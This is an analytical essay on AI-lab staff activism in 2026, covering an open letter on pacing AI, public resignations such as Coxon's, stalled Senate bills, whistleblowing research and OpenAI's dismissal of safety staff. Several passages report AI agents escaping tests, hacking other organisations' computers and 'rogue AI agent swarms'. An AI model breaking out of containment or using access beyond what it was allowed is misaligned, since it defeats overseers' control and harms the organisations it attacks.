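An open letter from AI staff asking the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and several of its co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google's head of AI safety, and Sutskever, who now runs his own company. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

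thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the first evening that compares the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and related Google staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The share of employees who signed was highest at Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed. Anthropic may employ more people who worry about AI, but some of its staff may also have signed because it was easy to do so there. At every company, more than 90% of employees didn't sign. Some of them probably disagreed with the letter, while others may not have seen it in time or may never sign petitions, so the figures don't reliably show how many employees are worried.

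### What happened by December?

The US government did several things about AI after July, but none of them created a way to pace AI development. In early August, the White House and the main AI companies agreed on a voluntary system for the government to review frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that President Trump had ordered officials in June to design the system, before the letter existed, and that the administration didn't plan to publish it.

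In September, after the heads of several labs had also spoken in favour of a slowdown, Trump rejected the idea. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that he saw AI mainly as a contest with China. Congress was divided and passed nothing. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the administration and its allies as isolated in insisting that AI should speed up without government ground rules. The United States and China agreed that month to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which could one day help them coordinate a slowdown, but Trump said he hadn't wanted to do much with China because America was ahead.

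On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump said the same day that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI.

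Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the accord's first deadlines were set on 3 December. The companies must hire their auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that control standards and board reviews have dates in January. Auditors could become useful for a slowdown, since a lab will hold back only if it can trust that its rivals are doing so too. But they will check each company's own controls, not how fast it trains new models, and the accord remains non-binding.

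OpenAI also restrained itself twice. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced it to pause model training, and in late September it halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. The breach would presumably have caused the first pause even without the letter. But Altman told an interviewer in September that "we are pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model. The signers may have helped make the word "pacing" respectable. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) borrowed the term for its advice on talks between the two governments.

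### When the chief executive signs too

Critics say that signers give up little and that the letters bind nobody. In the model of leverage, *Pacing the Frontier* puts almost no pressure on Anthropic or OpenAI, because employees who signed the letter won't leave a company for endorsing it. One reader of thezvi's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on the company's own managers, as in November 2023. *Pacing the Frontier* was meant to change US policy, and the reader compared it to physicists' letters against nuclear weapons, which had little political influence.

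Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous. He was glad the statement existed but thought it softened the truth. He objected to phrases such as "may need" and said the signers should have asked for the option to stop. thezvi agreed with much of this but defended the cautious wording, since a demand to stop would have lost many signatures. The wording affects how much each signature matters, because a cautious text attracts more important names but also lets a company endorse the letter without changing anything it does.

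An endorsed letter can still be useful to people outside the company. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said that policymakers don't know which issues matter, and that a credible public signal makes it politically safer for them to act. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that the labs may need to coordinate. If employees have been hiding their worries as Kuran describes, a list of over a thousand names makes it easier for the next person to speak. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, which their managers could do without anyone's permission.

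The value of one signature on this letter depends on whose it was. Readers treated 1,134 signatures and 1,324 as much the same, and an ordinary engineer's name probably changed nothing that had happened by December. But if Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had refused to sign, journalists would have had a very different story, and officials could have dismissed the signers as discontented staff. An ordinary employee who persuaded one of those people to sign probably did more than hundreds who only signed.

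The companies' endorsements may also make it a little awkward for them to lobby against the tools if a future government offers to build them. But Google's weapons pledge was more specific than anything in *Pacing the Frontier*, and Google dropped it once military work became more attractive. Employees who want an endorsement to last could ask their company for something easier to check, such as a published list of the conditions under which it would join a slowdown.

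## What changed when AI researchers resigned in public?

*Pacing the Frontier* had more than 1,300 signers. Six weeks after it came out, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for four months announced his resignation on the social network X, and his post drew over 100 million views. Better-known people had left frontier labs with much the same warning and reached far fewer readers. Comparing these resignations gives some idea of how much a warning's reach depends on who gives it and how much on when they give it.

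### Three earlier warnings

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the research behind modern AI and later won a Nobel Prize. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). He told the New York Times that he had expected general AI to be decades away and now thought it would come sooner. More than 60 senators attended private forums on AI after ChatGPT launched. The forums produced a framework but no law, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). ChatGPT had launched five months before Hinton resigned, and the senators would probably have met to discuss it even if he had stayed at Google.

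Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, days after Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with him. In a post that drew 6.1 million views, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Lawfare reports that Leike said the team struggled to get enough. OpenAI dissolved the team despite his warning. At least eight more safety researchers had left by late August, according to Fortune (2024), which left fewer people at OpenAI to object to its decisions. They may have followed Leike's example, or they may have had the same reasons for leaving.

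Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". His post reached about a million views in two days. He said his team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, and mentioned bioterrorism among other risks, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Such a general warning is open to interpretation, and Kara (2026), in *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety*, took it as a sign of growing pressure from governments. That same month, despite Sharma's resignation, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models became more powerful than it could control, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes.

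These view counts are only roughly comparable. X counts views rather than people, and Sharma's figure covers only the first 48 hours. Hinton gave his warning to a newspaper, so there is no similar figure for him. Still, over 100 million views is at least 16 times Leike's total and about 100 times Sharma's.

### Jacob Coxon's post

Coxon announced his resignation on X just after 8 p.m. Washington time on Tuesday 8 September. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, also gives Tuesday, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, dates the post to Monday, which would be 7 September. X builds the time of posting into each post's identification number. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) links to Coxon's post,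 and the number in that link gives a time of four minutes past midnight on 9 September, Greenwich time.

Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but kept racing because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly. He added that the people building AI sincerely believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" and were not saying so as a marketing stunt.

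Coxon did capabilities work, although ABC News calls him a safety researcher. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he was on the team responsible for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic has thousands of employees and can hire more, so losing him will have slowed it very little, and almost all of his influence came from what he said.

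He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, so he probably gave up a lot of money. That makes it hard to dismiss the post as an advertisement for how powerful Anthropic's models are. It is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong.

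He had little to reveal about Anthropic. He told Axios he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared the pressure to race would make it cut corners in future. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, found his interviews disappointing for this reason and wanted harder evidence of what he had seen.

Three of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic supported his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied 83 minutes later, going by the numbers on the two posts. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, followed about five hours later. He wrote that concern increased with seniority among employees.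 A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". All three still worked on safety at Anthropic, so they were better placed than Coxon to say how far its safety research had got.

### What became of the Senate bill?

Politicians reacted quickly. Within about 48 hours, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but he had begun pushing for that before Coxon resigned.

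The bill most likely to pass was one that Cruz was negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. LaCasse (2026), citing people who knew about the talks, writes that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill. That can't be the whole explanation, because senators rarely settle a complicated bill in two days and Gold described this one as already in the works. Coxon more likely sped the bill up than inspired it.

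Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the senators were considering requiring AI companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. Their draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), dozens of organisations urged the Senate not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards.

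The momentum lasted about a day. By 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) was reporting arguments over how far the bill should go. Five days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to legislate before the November elections had essentially gone. By 29 September, the talks had stopped. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported Cruz's statement that the committee could now take up the bill only after the elections, in the last weeks of the old Congress.

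Other members of Congress had their own bills. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) lists a federal programme to test AI systems, a compulsory "kill switch" and a comprehensive bill called the Frontier Act. The warnings drew new attention to several existing proposals. None of the three Senate bills described in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had a date for a vote. The Senate couldn't agree on the proposals it already had when Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, published another in October. Her framework gave the federal government a role in testing models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

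By early December, Congress had passed none of these bills. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, but any bill that hasn't passed by then expires, and its supporters will have to start again.

More attention couldn't do much about the people who were blocking the bills. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, indicated that his chamber would do nothing on AI before leaving for a six-week recess. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bill has a 40% chance in committee, a 40% chance in the full Senate and a 40% chance in the House, and that the president would sign only one such bill in twenty. Its chance of becoming law is

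0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.3%.

If a viral post raises each of the first three chances to 70% and leaves the president's unchanged, the bill has a 1.7% chance of becoming law. That is more than five times its chance without the post, but the bill will still almost certainly fail. Congress's record gave little reason to expect better odds. The News International notes that members had introduced more than 150 AI bills in a recent Congress, and none became law.

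### Nine hours on a Saturday

Coxon's post came four days before the heads of several labs called for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times. At 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 3,800-word essay arguing that labs needed to pace model development. He warned that rogue AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet in as little as six months. An hour later, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab formerly called xAI, wrote that "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the details needed work but that "the direction is correct".

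AI-related shares fell around the world on the following Monday, and Rozen attributes the fall to the executives' statements. Coxon told ABC News that the essay was "a substantial step" towards the slowdown he wanted.

Most of these four AI leaders held these views before Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned, so he did not change their minds. Amodei had said in January that AI was progressing too fast, and he signed the July letter. Axios reported that month that Altman had been talking about a need to slow development. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

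Musk's statement was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. He was responding to Amodei rather than Coxon, though Coxon may have influenced him indirectly by prompting Amodei to write his essay. Amodei had good reason to explain himself, since his alignment lead had just said in public that the company had no plan for superintelligence, and four days was enough time to write 3,800 words. Coxon probably affected the essay's timing more than its content.

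The executives may also have acted out of self-interest. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were an attempt to shape regulation in their favour. Amodei answered this kind of challenge by saying that American labs could slow down only by as much as they led China.

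### Did the labs slow down?

Much of the labs' restraint came before Coxon's post, so the post can't have caused it. OpenAI announced in early August that it was delaying its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks, and that new security measures would add an average of 20% to the computing power needed for some parts of training. On 2 September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some advanced training too.

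These pauses didn't last long. OpenAI had released Astra by early September. A few hours before Coxon posted, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

The weeks after the executives' statements were just as mixed. About ten days later, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day and cut their prices by as much as half, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026). Then, in the last days of September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced model and held back a new one. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that the company cancelled the new model because of safety problems found in testing, and warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. Altman had just promised to pace frontier development, so ignoring the test results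 would have been more embarrassing, but the results alone may have been enough to stop the release.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's essay. Nobody outside the company knows when the model would have come out otherwise, so the release doesn't prove that Anthropic had failed to slow down. Berkowitz wondered in September whether the labs agreed on what "slow" meant. Without an agreed measure, such as a limit on the computing power each lab may use for training in a year, outsiders can't tell whether a lab is keeping its promise.

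The companies' share sales are no better as evidence. In the same week as the other statements, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But Nolan had reported days earlier that OpenAI's plans were already slipping into 2027. Anthropic went ahead and listed its shares in November.

### An insider with better evidence

David Robinson's resignation drew no more attention than Coxon's, although Robinson knew more, which suggests that attention doesn't depend mainly on how much a person knows. Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches. He left in late September and published an essay in the Atlantic on 3 October.

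Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted labs to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where backup systems prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He thought new rules and laws would not be enough unless the culture changed too.

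This is more specific than anything in Coxon's post, and a lab could act on it, for example by giving its launches several independent safety checks. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures. The essay doesn't seem to have drawn anything like the reaction to Coxon. It came out a month before the elections, when the House was in recess and the Senate talks had already stopped. OpenAI had also already paused training and held back its new model, so the essay can't have caused those decisions, though Robinson may have argued for them before he left.

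### Why did Coxon's post spread so far?

The table compares the conditions in which Coxon's warning and the three earlier ones appeared.

| | Hinton, May 2023 | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views on X | No comparable figure | 6.1 million | About 1 million in two days | Over 100 million |
| Public opinion on data centres | Not yet an issue | Hardly an issue | Turning against them | Large majority opposed to one nearby |
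| AI agents had recently hacked companies | No | No | No | Yes |
| Colleagues still at the lab confirmed the warning | Not prominently | Not prominently | Not prominently | Yes, within hours |
| Recent letter from employees of several labs | No | No | No | Yes |
| Next US national election | 18 months away | Six months away | Nine months away | Eight weeks away |

There are only four cases, and nearly every condition changed from one to the next, so comparing them can't show how much each condition mattered. Some explanations still fit the details better than others.

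The incidents with AI agents are probably the most important factor. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers, so readers had a recent example of what Coxon was warning about. Coxon told ABC News that he hadn't expected much of a response and that the moment was "ripe". Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, pressing for a vote on their testing bill, wrote that recent attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about the danger. But the incidents had been public for weeks without producing a reaction on this scale, so they can't explain its timing.

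Lichtenberg emphasises opposition to data centres. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In two other polls, at least 71% opposed having one nearby. Over the summer, two governors who had welcomed the industry, a Republican and a Democrat, had moved to pause or restrict building. This opposition helps explain why politicians of both parties were willing to criticise AI companies. It is less helpful in explaining why people shared the post, since someone angry about an electricity bill may not be worried about human extinction. It also leaves much of the gap with Sharma unexplained, because opinion was already turning against data centres when he resigned.

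Hubinger's reply came early enough to affect most of the post's spread. The News International credits him with making the warning hard for senators to dismiss. This is plausible, because a company can't as easily suggest that a former employee is bitter or badly informed when its own alignment lead agrees with him. X's hourly view records would help test how much the reply affected the spread. If the post was already spreading fast in its first 83 minutes, the reply mattered less for the post's reach, though it may still have mattered to the senators.

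The July letter had made it more respectable for lab employees to worry in public, and may have made Hubinger and Marks more willing to reply. The election explains the politicians' speed better than it explains the number of views. But it can't fully explain their speed, since Leike resigned less than six months before a presidential election and got little response from Congress.

Coxon's wording may have helped too. Leike wrote mainly about one company's priorities, and Sharma about a world in peril. Coxon said that the people building AI thought it could kill everyone within a few years, a claim that readers can understand and repeat without knowing anything about AI labs.

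Finally, Coxon may have been lucky. Lichtenberg points to research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on how a claim can come to seem more plausible just because people keep hearing it. As in Granovetter's crowd, a small difference at the start, such as which accounts share a post first, can decide whether it reaches millions of people or only a few thousand. A false claim can spread this way as easily as a true one, so 100 million views are no evidence that Coxon is right. I don't think any single explanation fits the record. The incidents and the public mood probably made it likely that some insider's warning would reach a wide audience in 2026, but chance played a large part in whose it was.

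### What one person added

The clearest result of Coxon's resignation was the replies from his colleagues Hubinger and Marks, who would have had no reason to write those messages that night without his post. The resignation also probably made the Senate talks more urgent for a few days and hastened Amodei's essay.

The attention did not lead to a law, and it is doubtful that it led to any policy. The closest thing to a policy that followed was the voluntary White House accord of 29 September. The administration had been working on voluntary arrangements with the companies since the summer, so some agreement was likely without him, though the alarm in September may have made both sides keener to be seen signing one.

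Much of what Coxon added might have happened a little later anyway, because he wasn't the only insider ready to speak. Pachocki had written about the dangers of racing two days earlier, and Robinson resigned within weeks. Geoffrey Irving, who once worked at OpenAI, wrote in Time that he put the chance of extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%. Some of these people may have spoken partly because Coxon had. But suppose that without him, there would have been a one in three chance each month that another warning would have drawn wide public attention. The wait would then have averaged three months, and his post would have moved the public argument forward from about December to September.

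Congress could have made the three months valuable by passing a law, but it didn't. Voters did hear the argument before they chose the next Congress, though, and that may turn out to matter more than the stalled bill.

An employee who resigns in public probably won't get a reaction like the one Coxon got. The three posts on X averaged about 36 million views, but Coxon's accounted for nearly all the views, and even the other two are among the few that journalists remember. Employees have more control over how they resign. They can state the danger plainly, ask colleagues beforehand whether they would confirm it, and find out when lawmakers will be sitting. Coxon posted shortly before the House left for six weeks.

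## What does whistleblowing achieve, and what does it cost?

A lab can usually replace an engineer who leaves, but the replacement may never learn about a hidden fault that the engineer knew of. Coxon left with little inside information to reveal. Other employees have seen test results or contracts that nobody outside the company knows exist, and how much they can add by speaking depends on how many colleagues know the same thing.

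Suppose five people know that a lab skipped a required safety test, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. If one of them reports it, the chance that none of the other four does is 0.9^4, or about 66%, so hers would probably be the only report. If fifty people know, that chance falls to 0.9^49, or about 0.6%, so someone else would almost certainly report it if she didn't. But people who know that many others are aware of the problem may each leave the reporting to someone else. If that lowers each person's chance of reporting to 1%, the chance that hers is the only report rises to about 61%.

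Someone who resigns with a general warning is asking people to trust their judgment, whereas readers can check a document without trusting whoever supplied it. One document may be enough, but somebody still has to act on it. In 2015 Erika Cheung, a young laboratory worker, complained to a US health regulator about the blood-testing company Theranos. Inspectors found problems that put patients in immediate jeopardy, and the regulator barred the company's founder from running a laboratory for two years. Cheung's complaint was effective partly because the regulator could already inspect laboratories and close them, and no US agency has comparable power over frontier AI labs.

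### What studies of companies have found

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the frauds that didn't come out through the companies' own management. Auditors exposed 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, exposed 7%, even though it was their job to look.

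Payments seem to have encouraged employees to report fraud. In healthcare, where American law often pays whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways, so the payments may not explain the whole gap. The study includes only frauds that somebody caught. In later work, the same three economists estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected, and nobody knows how many employees noticed those and kept quiet.

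Most whistleblowers never contact a journalist or a regulator. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) examined more than a million internal hotline reports by employees of American public companies. Companies with one standard deviation more reports had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years. Managers may have fixed problems before anyone sued, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and attract fewer lawsuits. The study can't fully separate these explanations, but its results are evidence against the idea that frequent hotline reports are a sign of a bad company.

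Whistleblowers also seem to make enforcement more effective. Andrew Call and colleagues (2018) compared American enforcement actions over false financial statements with and without a whistleblower. Actions involving a whistleblower led to larger fines and longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner. However, employees may be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would bring heavier penalties anyway.

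Estimates of retaliation vary enormously:

| Who was studied | How many suffered retaliation | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Named employees who exposed large frauds (Dyck and colleagues) | 82% lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed | A few dozen people at most, all in prominent cases |
| US workers who reported misconduct (Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2020) | 79% | Workers' own accounts, which can include minor slights |
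| US federal employees identified as the source of a report (Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010) | About a third reported threats or reprisals | Government jobs are harder to lose |

In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's 2017 survey, the figure was 44%. Retaliation is very unlikely to have nearly doubled in three years, so the surveys are a poor guide to the exact risk, but they do suggest that retaliation is common. A lab employee who goes public under their own name is probably most like the people in the fraud study.

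### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in May 2021. She gave them to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing articles based on them that September. In one internal study, 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Haugen revealed her identity on television on 3 October and testified to the Senate two days later.

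Haugen drew immense publicity, but changes in the law were slower and harder to credit to her. Two senators who had questioned her introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The European Union passed a major law on online platforms in 2022, and Haugen spoke to its parliament in support of strict rules. But the European Commission had proposed that law in December 2020, before she left Facebook.

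Facebook's own conduct changed a little. Two weeks after the articles began, it paused work on a version of Instagram for children, which 44 state attorneys general had already asked it to abandon. Her documents probably explain the timing. In November 2021 a group of states opened an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people, and in October 2023 dozens of states sued the company, by then called Meta. The lawsuits are probably her clearest legal effect, because the states needed evidence of what the company knew, and outsiders could hardly have obtained it without her or a court order.

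Haugen's disclosures may also have made Meta more secretive. In 2025 a group of current and former employees told Congress that after the disclosures, Meta's lawyers had begun to screen, edit and sometimes block research on children's safety. Meta denied suppressing research. If the employees are right, the disclosures made it harder for later whistleblowers to find anything to disclose. A frontier lab could similarly respond to a leak by testing less or putting less in writing.

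### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose shares in the company's profits that they had already earned. Outsiders had begun to suspect that there was such an agreement because so many former employees went silent when asked about it.

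Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned that April and refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million. He said it was at least 85% of his family's wealth. Because he hadn't signed, he could say publicly what he had given up.

On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement in Vox. Sam Altman said the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, so Kokotajlo kept his, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

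He didn't do this alone, since Piper needed documents that other people must have supplied. But his refusal gave the story a named person who had made a sacrifice. The effect then spread to Anthropic, which admitted in July 2024 that it had put similar terms in some severance agreements and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

This was a much better result than most petitions get, partly because the demand was small. OpenAI could drop the clause without giving up a contract or delaying a model, while keeping it would have worried every employee who owned shares. Kokotajlo changed who could speak about the company, which is easier than changing what it builds.

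In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks,
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation,
- let staff discuss risks openly as long as they protect trade secrets, and
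- not punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not illegal. Within a year, lawmakers in California and in Congress took up this argument. The 13 signers were far fewer than the thousands who have signed other letters, but they described a specific gap in the law that legislators could fill.

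### The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in autumn 2026, and the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. All three had done work that outsiders were following closely. Tomek Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, an independent organisation OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation and was trying to get several labs to keep their models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular.

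OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, but gave no details. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI later described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

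The three replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on 8 October. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information, and say they believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also gave an individual account:

- Korbak says managers told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job and that the company was still working out its rules during the investigation.
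- Wang says the reason she heard was that she had read an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni says he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and understood that senior people supported his work. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

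These accounts contradict OpenAI's less directly than they seem to. Korbak could have broken a rule about sensitive information while doing exactly what his job required, particularly if the rule was new or unclear. To tell whether OpenAI was retaliating, an investigator would need to know what he shared, what the written rule was at the time, and whether the company had let others do the same. OpenAI has published none of this. A similar dispute followed its dismissal of researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He said the company had objected to his sharing a document with outside researchers, and that he had earlier warned the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him because of the warning.

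No court or outside investigator appears to have made findings about the 2026 dismissals by early December. Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed. They were then in the minority and couldn't compel him to answer.

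The dismissals may discourage other employees whichever side is right. Someone at OpenAI who wants to show an outside evaluator a worrying result can't tell from the public statements which kinds of sharing are safe. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. In their letter, the three asked for clear written rules for working with evaluators, which would help even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate.

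### Whom does the law protect in December 2026?

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. A lab employee's protection depends on where they work, what their job is, what they report and whom they tell.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Whom they can tell | Does it cover lawful but dangerous conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or breaches of SB 53 | Managers, certain colleagues, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Only if the risk is catastrophic |
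| California's general law | Employees | Breaches of any law | Managers, certain colleagues, government bodies | No |
| New York's general law | Current and former employees, contractors | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies | Yes |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud against shareholders and some related crimes | Managers, federal agencies, Congress | No |
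| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | The company, authorities and sometimes the public | Not directly |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US, not in force) | Current and former employees, contractors | Breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators, Congress | Yes |

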